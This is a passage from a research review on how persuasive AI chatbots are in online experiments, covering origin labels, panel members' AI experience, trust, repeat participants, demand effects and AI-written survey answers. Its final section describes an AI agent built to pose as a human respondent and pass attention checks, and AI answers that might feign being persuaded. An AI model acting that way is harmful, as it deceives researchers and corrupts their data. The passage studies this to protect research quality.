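One experiment lowered trust in the AI for a randomly chosen group and then measured persuasion. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate an AI for three rounds in April 2026. They came from a Prolific quota sample that matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. Some read that the AI was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were in fact GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed. Participants debated either whether some government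 surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

The Chinese label reduced what the researchers call human-like trust, meaning trust in the AI's good intentions and integrity. It didn't reduce trust in the AI's competence or significantly affect how far people changed their minds. People didn't argue back more, either. Only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and the proportion was similar for the two labels.

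This result counts against the simplest version of the idea that distrust blocks persuasion. If people heavily discounted an AI's arguments when they doubted its intentions, the Chinese label should have made the AI less persuasive. Distrust could still block persuasion if people mainly care whether the AI is competent, because the label didn't change their trust in its competence.

The experiment also could not rule out a moderate effect of the label. Opinions moved by 10.4 points on average, and the equivalence test ruled out only differences larger than about 5 points between the labels, so an AI labelled as Chinese could have been a quarter less persuasive without the researchers noticing. The 10.4-point average is also not a persuasion effect, because everyone debated an AI and random changes in people's answers could again look like persuasion.

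Liu and colleagues also dropped 40 people who couldn't remember the AI's name or country, which left 222 people in the Chinese group and 181 in the American one. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is to test a label that people have noticed. But the exclusion happened after the conversation, so if more people forgot one label than the other, the remaining groups may no longer be as comparable as random assignment made them.

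The biggest limit is that, whatever its label, GPT-4o behaved politely and argued like the American model it was, and that neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. People might react differently to an AI from China that defended China's position on Taiwan. A 2026 study by DiGiuseppe and Robison found, in contrast, that an AI persuades less when people think it has a partisan bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Americans may feel more hostility towards the other party than towards a distant rival country.

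They also did not run the reverse experiment in China. For people in most countries, the best-known chatbots are foreign, and reactions to them may depend on how people feel about the United States. Feelings about one's own country could also matter. Americans with an inflated and defensive view of their nation's greatness changed their minds slightly less, whether the AI was supposedly American or Chinese. If people in other countries differ in this trait, they might resist domestic AI as much as foreign AI.

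### How to isolate the effect of language

None of these experiments can show whether a result comes from a model's weakness in a language or from the attitudes of the people who speak it. Biswas and colleagues changed the readers along with the language. The Hebrew and Japanese experiments used one language each, and the label experiment used only English.

A better design would start with the test proposed earlier, in which researchers randomly assign bilingual people, such as Poles fluent in English, to one language or the other. They would need to assign the language of the opinion questions separately, so that their translation doesn't affect the comparison.

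That would measure the effect of language on persuasion, but it would not separate the two causes. To do that, the researchers could give half of each group a live conversation and the other half a fixed set of arguments that professional translators had made equally good in both languages. Suppose, with invented figures, that the live AI moves people 10 points in English and 6 in Polish. If the fixed arguments move both groups 7 points, the AI probably argues less well in Polish. If they move people 7 points in English and 4 in Polish, people respond differently to the languages even when the arguments are equally good. To test whether that difference has anything to do with AI, the researchers could tell a random half of the readers that an AI wrote the fixed arguments and tell the rest that a person did.

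Each participant should use only one language, because experience in one can carry over to the other. Biswas and colleagues found this when 32 bilingual writers used Llama to help them write advertisements in English and Spanish. Writers who started in English had it generate text 28 times for their English advertisement, compared with 10 times for those who started in Spanish, although the English assistant was the same. A clumsy conversation in Polish could likewise make people take a later one in English less seriously.

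Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If people's opinions vary as much as they did in the label experiment, researchers would need about 900 people per language for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point gap, a quarter of the British effect. Finding out whether that gap differs between live conversations and fixed arguments would take about four times as many people in total. Because bilingual people tend to differ from others in their country in education and exposure to foreign media, the experiment would show what role language plays, but not how persuasive the AI is among Poles who speak only Polish.

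### Simulated foreign audiences

Recruiting thousands of people in many countries is expensive, so some researchers have asked whether AI could stand in for human participants. In an early test, *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024), Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin had GPT-3.5 impersonate 7,286 real people from 14 European countries and Israel. Those people had read a news article about the economy in a 2020 study. Different versions of the article blamed politicians, immigrants, both or nobody for the country's troubles.

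When everything was in English and the prompts stated each person's country, the estimated effects on simulated and real readers had the same direction 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The simulated effects were often badly wrong in size. Blaming immigrants lowered persuasion by 0.11 points on a 1-to-7 scale among real readers, but by 0.75 points among readers simulated by GPT-3.5. Real readers who felt unfairly treated were considerably more persuaded than others, while simulated readers who felt this way differed little from other simulated readers. Writing the prompts in each reader's own language made the simulated differences between countries less accurate.

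Kwok and colleagues compared how strongly Greeks and Swedes agreed with the article's message overall. Their statistical model assumed that blaming immigrants had the same effect in every country, so they never tested whether GPT-3.5 could predict where a given message would be more persuasive. A researcher would need that prediction to replace a foreign experiment.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, but newer models are not clearly free of the problem. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models a survey of cultural values in English and Chinese, sometimes with instructions to answer as a person from China or the United States. GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave answers close to the American results when surveyed in English without such instructions. None of the three came close to the Chinese results in any version of the test, though an older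 model, GPT-4.1, did when the survey was in Chinese. The study did not test persuasion, but a model that can't reproduce what people in a country believe is a doubtful guide to what would change their minds.

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Persuasion Simulations with Cultural and Speaker-Specific Information*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had AIs with profiles from eight countries try to persuade each other. Repeatedly reminding the AIs of their profiles raised the share of messages with specific evidence from 4% to 23%, or to about 26% when the AIs also used their characters' native languages. But the system also checked each message against the typical views of the speaker's country and had the AI revise any message that conflicted with them. Many real people hold views that are not typical of their country, and a simulation that removes those views can't show how these people would respond.

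## Whether experience with AI makes panel members easier or harder to persuade

Findings from online panels could be wrong even for the panel's own country if members have more experience with chatbots than the public and that experience changes how much an AI persuades them. We have good evidence for the first condition, at least in the United States in 2024. The second is much less certain, though the few estimates tend to show that experienced users are somewhat easier to persuade.

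### How panel members differ from the public

The most direct comparison comes from the Sentience Institute, which surveys Americans about their attitudes to AI. In November and December 2024, it gave the same questions to 1,510 Prolific members and to 1,099 people recruited by the polling firm Ipsos and other panel companies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports large differences between the two groups.

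| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Works with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Has a bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Average politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |
| Average score for perceived threat from AI | 4.47 | 4.72 |

The researchers recruited the Prolific members through the site's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and party. The sample matched the census closely on age and sex but still contained more than twice as many people who had talked with an AI, so quotas of this kind don't remove the difference in AI experience.

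The size of the difference depends on the question. Prolific members scored only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the Ipsos sample when asked how often they interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and "can choose their own behavior". This may be because some chatbot users don't think of a chatbot as choosing its own behaviour. Prolific may also have many more people who have tried an AI, but not many more who use one all day.

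The Ipsos sample represents the public imperfectly because it too consists of volunteers from online panels. Its quotas also cover education, income and region, but both samples exclude people who never answer online surveys, and those people probably use chatbots less. The true gap could therefore be wider than the table shows.

A British survey suggests that Prolific's lead in AI experience may be smaller than the Ipsos figure implies. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,499 eligible voters, taken just after the July 2024 general election. Of these, 1,024 (41%) used chatbots, and about 13% of the whole sample had used one to look into politics or current affairs before the vote. In the Ipsos sample, only 29% had talked with a robot or AI, even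 though the British survey came first. The countries and the questions both differ, so the comparison is rough. If the true American figure were also 41%, Prolific's lead would be 23 percentage points instead of 35.

These figures are about two years old, which is a long time for this technology. In February 2023, only 15% of the workers in a study on Mechanical Turk were familiar with ChatGPT. As use spreads, the gap between panel members and the public in ever having used a chatbot must shrink, because once 90% of the public has tried one, no panel can be more than 10 percentage points ahead. The gap in heavy use needn't shrink at the same rate, and could even widen for a while if people who do paid work online start using chatbots daily while most others use them only occasionally.

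Reweighting panels by AI experience may not correct for how their members differ from other people. Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of the difference in attitudes between their Prolific and Ipsos samples could be explained by measured traits, including age, income, politics and experience with AI. Those traits predicted that Prolific members would see more threat from AI than the Ipsos sample, but they saw less. The researchers conclude that screening for members with little exposure to AI wouldn't reproduce the Ipsos answers. This finding concerns levels of opinion, and a persuasion effect may be easier to correct. Still, it suggests that people who join Prolific differ from others in ways that a question about chatbot use won't capture.

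### Whether frequent users move further

Frequent users may be more at ease with a chatbot or more aware of its mistakes, so experience could make them easier or harder to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that AI persuasion might limit itself if people learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. The paper adds that the evidence for this is weak so far because labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. But a label could make messages less persuasive to experienced users and more persuasive to others, leaving the average effect unchanged.

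The only direct estimates for chatbot use come from the election experiments in Canada and Poland. They were produced because two referees, Nai and Vargiu, asked whether participants' everyday use of language models was driving part of the effect, beyond their trust in AI. In the reply published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers describe a question they had added to the two new experiments. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they regularly use large language models in their everyday life or work. The next table shows how much the effect of the standard chatbot rose with that rating. The comparison group is people who talked to an AI arguing for the other candidate.

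| Outcome | Increase in effect with more AI use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, candidate preference (points) | 2.4 | −0.3 to 5.0 |
| Canada, vote for Carney (percentage points) | 3.2 | −0.2 to 6.5 |
| Canada, vote for Poilievre (percentage points) | 1.0 | −2.3 to 4.4 |
| Poland, candidate preference (points) | 0.8 | −2.6 to 4.2 |
| Poland, vote for Trzaskowski (percentage points) | 0.5 | −4.4 to 5.4 |
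| Poland, vote for Nawrocki (percentage points) | 0.0 | −4.2 to 4.1 |

The reply doesn't state how much more AI use each increase refers to, but the natural guess is one standard deviation, a common choice in this kind of analysis. It can't be one step on the 0 to 100 rating, because the effect would then be 237 points larger for Canadians who use AI constantly than for those who never do. If it is one standard deviation, the average Canadian effect of 10.0 points would be about 12.4 for someone one standard deviation above the average in AI use, and about 7.6 for someone one below.

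The researchers concluded that AI habits were not a key moderator, and Nai and Vargiu found this convincing, but the estimates don't justify that much confidence. If we combine the two results for candidate preference, giving the more precise one more weight, the effect rises by 1.8 points per standard deviation of AI use, with an interval from −0.3 to 3.9. The average effect was about 10 points in both countries. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, but also with an effect nearly 40% larger when AI use is one standard deviation higher. They do count against heavy users being much harder to persuade.

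Narrowing the Canadian margin of error to 1 point would take about seven times as many participants. The British experiments were on that scale and recorded how much participants trusted AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues used those answers to help personalise the models' arguments, and their main paper doesn't report whether people who trusted AI more were more persuaded.

Some other differences between Prolific users and the public look less worrying. In exploratory analyses, Lin and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on education, gender or race, so a surplus of graduates should bias the results little. They found some evidence of smaller effects among older people, but age quotas largely correct for this.

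### Why self-reported use can't show the cause

Researchers randomly assign the conversations but not participants' prior use of AI. If future studies do find that frequent users change their views more, the cause could therefore be a related trait, such as age or political interest. Causation might also run the other way, because people who find a chatbot's answers convincing are more likely to keep using it.

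Self-reports also contain errors, which usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. One person who opens ChatGPT twice a week may call that regular use, while another who opens it every morning may not. If such differences in interpretation accounted for half of the variation in the ratings, a true increase of 2.5 points per standard deviation of AI use would appear as about 1.8. Heavy users may also take surveys differently, for instance by having AI write their answers.

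However, researchers don't need to know why AI use is linked to persuasion to correct a panel result. If frequent users change their views more because they are young, weighting by AI use still helps, as long as frequent users on the panel resemble frequent users elsewhere.

If using chatbots makes people easier to persuade, the public will become more persuadable as use spreads, and so more like today's panels. If persuadable people merely take up chatbots sooner, wider use won't change how persuadable anyone is. To test which explanation is right, researchers could recruit people who rarely use chatbots, ask a random half to use one every day for two months, and then run an ordinary persuasion experiment on everyone.

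### Trust is a separate matter

Plenty of people rely on tools they have doubts about, so frequent use of AI doesn't necessarily mean trust in it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people made decisions in a fictional scenario they had no prior knowledge of, while an AI assistant argued against the experts' recommendations. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded by it and relied on it more. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher also relied on it more, but they didn't trust it more.

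The evidence linking trust in AI to persuasion is also more consistent than the evidence on AI use. Across their experiments, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, although it also persuaded people with little trust. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many traits for those that best predict the size of the effect. This is a reasonable way to look for moderators, but it is exploratory, and findings about trust have the same problems of interpretation as findings about use.

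Panel members seem to trust AI slightly more, which would matter if trust does moderate persuasion. Prolific participants see AI as less of a threat than Ipsos participants do, and the difference is statistically clear but only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fearing AI less isn't quite the same as believing what it tells you, though, since someone may worry about superintelligence and still believe what ChatGPT says about tax policy.

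### Changing what people believe about the AI

Researchers can't easily give people years of experience with AI, but they can change what people believe about an AI just before it tries to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this with 2,144 Americans from a Prolific quota sample. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. GPT-4.1 then argued against that belief in a three-round conversation.

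Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen, and the others read true information about possible AI bias. One quarter read a general reminder that AI can be biased. The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and half of these participants also read about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

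Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23% (9% to 35%). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest one.

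The warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. Some people selected for holding a mistaken belief would have given a milder answer the second time even without talking to the AI, and because everyone in the experiment talked to it, the results can't separate that shift from persuasion. If the shift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 steps, the warning removed 34% of the persuasion effect.

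These results show that people's beliefs about an AI can change how much it persuades them, which correlations alone couldn't establish. But the belief had to be fairly specific. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general reminder about bias, and the strongest warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.1 standard deviations. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, labeling the AI as Chinese lowered trust in its intentions without clearly reducing persuasion. People may discount an AI mostly when they think it has taken the other side in the argument.

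The transcripts suggest how this happens. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than the others, rather than losing interest or dismissing the AI. Someone using a chatbot at home, without being paid to take part, might just close it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested whether the warning reduced persuasion less among people who had trusted AI beforehand, and found no evidence that it did. This result doesn't show whether people who trust AI are persuaded more in an ordinary conversation.

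One field experiment assigned people an experience with AI. In 2023, researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk and offered them a choice between two tasks, one of which paid three times as much. Workers then learned that either an algorithm or a member of the hiring team had judged them suitable or unsuitable for the better-paid task. The decision was actually random, and everyone did the same work, rating a set of expert comments. Each set was mostly favourable to AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Several days later, 1,502 workers answered a seemingly unrelated survey about whether governments should use algorithms in decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps.

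Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these opinions, whether the algorithm gave workers the better job or denied it to them. The workers had noticed the algorithm, since those under it were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading favourable comments about AI changed opinions by about 0.04 on the researchers' scale, compared with at most 0.01 for having an algorithmic boss.

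A single decision by an unseen algorithm is a poor proxy for months of talking to a chatbot, and the researchers measured support for AI in government, not how easily an AI could persuade people. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that contact with AI alone changes people's attitudes to it. What people have heard about AI may matter more. Prolific members differ from the public in this too, as they reported reading and watching more about AI than the Ipsos sample did.

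### How far off could a panel result be?

We can now ask how strongly AI experience would have to change the persuasion effect for a panel to be wrong by a quarter. Take the British average of 9.4 points, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, as the panel's result, and suppose that the effect on the public is a quarter smaller, or about 7.05 points. By the formula given at the start, the error of 2.35 points equals the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in effects. With 64% of the panel and 29% of the public having talked with an AI, the two groups' effects would have to differ by

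$$\frac{2.35}{0.64-0.29} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}.$$

The AI would have to move people by 11.8 points if they had talked with an AI before, and by 5.1 points if they had not. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation combines American shares with an effect measured in Britain. The next table shows the same calculation for the other measures of experience in the Sentience Institute's survey.

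| Trait | Share of Prolific | Share of Ipsos | Effect needed among people with the trait (points) | Effect needed among people without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Has had any of the listed experiences | 84% | 52% | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| Owns an AI or robotic device | 43% | 29% | 19.0 | 2.2 |
| Works with AI | 31% | 19% | 22.9 | 3.3 |

In all four rows, the panel overstates the effect. The panel would understate it by a quarter only if the AI moved people who had already talked with one by 7.0 points and everyone else by 13.7.

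In every row, the AI has to be at least twice as persuasive with one group as with the other. This is possible, since people who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points in the same British experiments, well above the average. But it would be surprising if having once talked to a chatbot doubled the effect, because that experience is only loosely connected to the argument.

The Canadian and Polish estimates allow a more direct check. Suppose AI experience follows a bell curve, and everyone above some point on it has talked with an AI. If 64% of the panel and 29% of the public have done so, the average panel member is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average member of the public. If the effect rises by 1.8 points per standard deviation of experience, the panel overstates it by about 1.6 points of a 10-point effect, or 16%. At the upper end of the interval, 3.9 points, the panel would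 overstate the effect by about 35%, and at the lower end it would understate it by about 3%.

The gap was only 0.2 standard deviations on the question about how often people interact with AI, so the same estimate implies an error of about 4%, with an upper end of about 8%. My best guess from these numbers is that AI experience made American panels in 2024 overstate persuasion by about a tenth. The error could be as large as a quarter, but only if the gap in experience is as wide as the question about conversations suggests.

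The error should also shrink as chatbots spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the panel and 75% of the public now use them, and that the AI moves users 11 points towards its position. For the average effect to be a quarter smaller in the public than in the panel, the AI would have to push everyone else almost 5 points away. Whether people have used a chatbot could then hardly explain so large an error, and researchers would need to ask how much people use chatbots and what for.

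Suspicion of the AI can also account for only a limited difference between the public and the panel. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment cut persuasion by 28%. If suspicion had that effect, persuasion would be a quarter weaker among the public than on the panel only if nearly 90% of the public were suspicious and nobody on the panel was. Even with a 40% cut, the upper end of their interval, the share of suspicious people would have to be more than 60 percentage points higher among the public than on the panel.

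## Practised survey takers, attention and answers written by AI

Panel members have usually taken part in many studies. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined the Prolific records of 408 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, or about 1,750 each. All 408 used ChatGPT weekly and had agreed to share their data, so they may be more active than most members. Still, panel members who take part in a persuasion experiment have probably taken surveys before.

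Practice could make the measured persuasion effect larger or smaller. People who have done a similar task before may already know the arguments or remember their last answer, which would make the effect smaller. People who guess what the researchers hope to find might change their answers more to oblige them, or might resist the chatbot. Careful reading, which attention checks encourage, should make the effect larger. Wanting to stay in good standing with the platform should probably also make it larger, since it gives people a reason to do the task properly and perhaps to be agreeable.

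### Taking part again and again

The best evidence that familiarity shrinks effects predates AI conversations. For *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Jesse Chandler and colleagues had people do the same 12 psychology tasks twice, a few days to a month apart. The average effect fell 23%, from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.63, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. It fell most among people who did a different version of the task the second time. Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the cause.

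Effects don't always shrink when people repeat an experiment. In nine experiments on perception, memory and language, effects were just as large when Mechanical Turk participants returned a few days later. But the aims of those tasks were hard to guess, and participants had little room to choose their answers. They have plenty of room in a persuasion experiment, so Chandler's result is probably the better guide.

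*Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) showed that the same people were likely to take part in multiple related studies on that site. Repeat participation is also common in AI persuasion research. In February 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues corrected their account of the 2025 British experiments to separate the number of responses from the number of people. The table compares those experiments with two later projects by overlapping teams.

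| Research | Responses or conversations | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy experiments of 2025 | 76,977 | 42,357 | 1.8 |
| Petition and donation studies | 17,950 | 14,779 | 1.2 |
| AI against human persuaders, policy opinions | 16,088 | 4,055 | 4.0 |

Different projects probably share many participants too. Sehgal and colleagues put Prolific's active British membership in 2026 at 53,504, not many more than the number of people who took part in the 2025 experiments alone. Membership changes over time, but a new British study on Prolific will almost certainly include many people who have already argued with a chatbot in an earlier study.

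*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two petition studies, one run in September 2025 and the other in March 2026. If nobody took the same study twice, the totals imply that 3,171 people took part in both, nearly a third of the second study's 9,950. The researchers debriefed participants after the first study, so those who returned had good reason to recognise the second. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The models and instructions also changed between the studies, so practice may not explain the increase, but these results give no sign that participants were learning to resist.

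In the 2025 British experiments, about 45% of responses came from people who had already given at least one. The AI's average effect was 9.4 points, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. If the effect was 23% smaller on repeat occasions, as in Chandler's tasks, it would have been about 10.5 points on a first occasion. This is a rough guess and may be too high, because Chandler's participants repeated identical tasks, while people in the British experiments could get a new issue each time.

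Discussing the same issue again should matter more. In the earlier model of prior knowledge, ten pieces of evidence moved someone from 40 to 50 on the scale when her existing knowledge was worth 30 pieces. A second conversation with ten new pieces would move her only 6 points, because she would now know more and be closer to the AI's position. If the AI repeated itself, she might not move at all. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could return for several sessions. Each session within a study covered a different issue, but some participants discussed the same issue again in a later study.

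The analysis in that paper adjusts for how many conversations each person had already had. This removes any general drift in ratings between sessions, but it assumes that the AI's effect is the same in a first conversation as in a fifth. Testing this assumption would require letting the effect vary with the number of earlier conversations. The researchers report that the AI's advantage over human persuaders held in people's first sessions, but the main paper doesn't compare the AI's own effect in first and later conversations.

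Frequent participants also count for more in an average across conversations. If half the participants had one conversation each and the other half had seven, the second half would supply seven eighths of the conversations. Any trait that brings people back, such as enjoying arguing with an AI, would then be over-represented even relative to the panel.

Researchers could study much of this cheaply. Since 2016, Prolific has let them select members by how many studies they have completed, as Damer (2016) explains in *New prescreening filter*. They could run the same experiment on people who have completed fewer than ten studies and on people who have completed more than a thousand. A difference between the two groups would show how far the usual results depend on experienced participants, though it wouldn't prove that practice was the cause.

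### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants who spend ten minutes hearing the case for a carbon target, and then see the same three questions again, may well suspect that the researchers hope their answers will change. The comparison group chats about cats and gets no such hint. If participants try to oblige, they will inflate the measured persuasion effect, because comparing the two groups doesn't remove a bias that affects only one of them.

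Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers expected to find. One experiment tested whether people become more willing to allow a white supremacist rally after reading an article that stresses free speech. Participants who were told the hypothesis didn't confirm it any more strongly than the rest. Offering some of them 25 cents to answer as the researchers hoped changed the results in some experiments but made no detectable difference on average.

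Gaurav Sood offers a less comforting explanation in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019), which is that people may not have gone along with the hypothesis because they never took it in. Without any information, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list. Stating it explicitly raised that share by only 14 and 19 percentage points in the first two experiments on Mechanical Turk. If knowing the aim would make someone move 5 points further, but telling everybody makes only another 15% of participants aware of it, the average effect grows by 0.75 points, which is very hard to detect.

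A more recent test used Prolific, where people read more carefully. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) covers 2,254 members, who played a game about sharing money, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Telling them the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but didn't measurably change their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

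*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues pushed answers towards the hypothesis by about 0.2 standard deviations, but the likely range for a new study ran from a moderate push against it to a large push in its favour. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated that weak cues moved answers by an average of 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks. Strong cues moved them by about 0.6, according to a World Bank summary.

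In one recent AI persuasion experiment, a standard deviation was about 27 points on the opinion scale, so a weak cue would shift answers by 3.5 points and a strong one by 16. Even the smaller shift is more than a third of the British effect. The review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design normally deals with it. That seems right for most experiments, but few have a treatment as blunt as a chatbot that argues for one side, and these tests of compliance were not designed around one.

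Some AI studies did check what participants knew. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) gave people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one view of social media, then asked them what the study was about. Most thought it was about opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants. But a slanted suggestion mid-sentence is much easier to miss than an open argument.

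*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides more useful evidence, from an experiment with 1,500 people. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with giving no notice, while only labelling it as an AI made almost no difference. If participants mainly wanted to please the researchers, knowing the aim should have increased the persuasive effect. The notice described the chatbot's intentions and not the researchers' hopes, so this isn't a pure test of compliance. But the two are hard to separate in practice, since anyone who works out the study's purpose will also realise that the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

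This supports the idea that panel studies understate persuasion because their participants are practised. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of panel members would spot the chatbot's aim unprompted, compared with a fifth of the public, and that spotting it has the same effect as reading the notice. The persuasive effect would then be about 2 points smaller in the panel than in the public.

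Follow-up results also suggest that compliance isn't the whole explanation. In a study comparing AI with human persuaders, researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect, measured against people who had a non-political chat, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The researchers argue that people who were inattentive, or were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, would hardly show an effect after so long. This is good evidence that some of the change was real, but it can't show how much, because the other 11 points could have been sincere opinions that faded or polite answers that participants didn't repeat.

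The petition studies provide a different check. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the campaign. Politeness might lead someone to move a survey slider a few points, but it's a weaker reason to do all this.

### Attention and approval

Online panels differ greatly in how carefully their members read. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read than people on Mechanical Turk, members of Qualtrics panels or undergraduates. They calculated that each good respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 through Qualtrics. These differences help explain why persuasion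 researchers keep using Prolific and CloudResearch.

These participants are very attentive. In the two petition studies, 73 of 8,412 people and 66 of 10,317 failed the attention check, less than 1% in each. Most people failed the check that Peyton and colleagues used on Lucid, though that check may have been harder. If attention matters as much to AI persuasion as it seemed to in their trust experiment, studies on Prolific will tend to overstate the effect on a less attentive public.

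Researchers can refuse to pay for poor work, and many studies admit only members with a high approval rate, so Mummolo and Peterson describe Mechanical Turk's workers as especially attentive to what researchers expect. Refusals are very rare on Prolific, where Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers had approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions. Members may worry about their record anyway, since one refusal could shut them out of later studies, and access to those is worth far more than a 25-cent bonus. But they protect their record by finishing the task and passing the checks, and they don't have to agree with the chatbot to get paid, so approval probably affects the results mostly through attention.

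### When an AI writes the answers

All of this assumes that a person is answering, but in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's 2025 survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third said they had used AI to help answer survey questions, though fewer than 10% did so often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Men, Republicans, graduates and newer Prolific members were somewhat more likely to use AI.

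A program could also take the survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that gave coherent, plausible answers and passed the standard checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel, where an agent needs a credible account history and has to evade systems that detect coordinated activity. The distinction is fair, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

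The damage to a persuasion estimate depends on how the AI-written answers respond to the conversation. Let $E$ be the effect on real participants, $c$ the share of participants whose ratings come from an AI, and $A$ the effect on those ratings. Then

$$\text{measured effect} = (1-c)\,E + c\,A .$$

If the AI gives the same ratings whatever the chatbot argued, $A$ is zero and the estimate shrinks. With a true effect of 9.4 points, 10% contamination would lower the estimate to 8.5 points. A simulation cited by Sehgal and colleagues found the same proportional drop, from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, when 10% of answers were AI-assisted.

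But an AI answering as a participant might act persuaded, perhaps because it has inferred the study's purpose. If its ratings moved 40 points, 5% contamination would raise the estimate from 9.4 to 10.9 points. Sehgal and colleagues cite a second projection, in which 4.4% of answers were AI-assisted and inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. The assisted answers would have to show an effect about 52 percentage points larger than the rest to do that.

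A participant who has ChatGPT write her side of the conversation but rates the policy herself is a different case, because the rating is still her own opinion. She may have skimmed the chatbot's arguments, and if so, her opinion will change less than if she had written her own replies, though people outside the study could also skim.

Sehgal and colleagues estimated how often survey takers use AI by matching the 408 members' Prolific submissions to ChatGPT conversations that took place at the same time. AI had helped with 1.0% of submissions (95% interval 0.7% to 1.3%), with no detectable rise over more than three years. This is consistent with the much higher figures from surveys, because 68% of the members had used AI for a submission at least once but few did so regularly. Of all the cases, 64% came from 21 people.

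The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of the members used other AI services at least monthly and the researchers couldn't see that use. It could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average member. Members may use AI more in persuasion studies than in most others, since help from AI was more common in longer tasks and a chat with a persuader requires a lot of writing.

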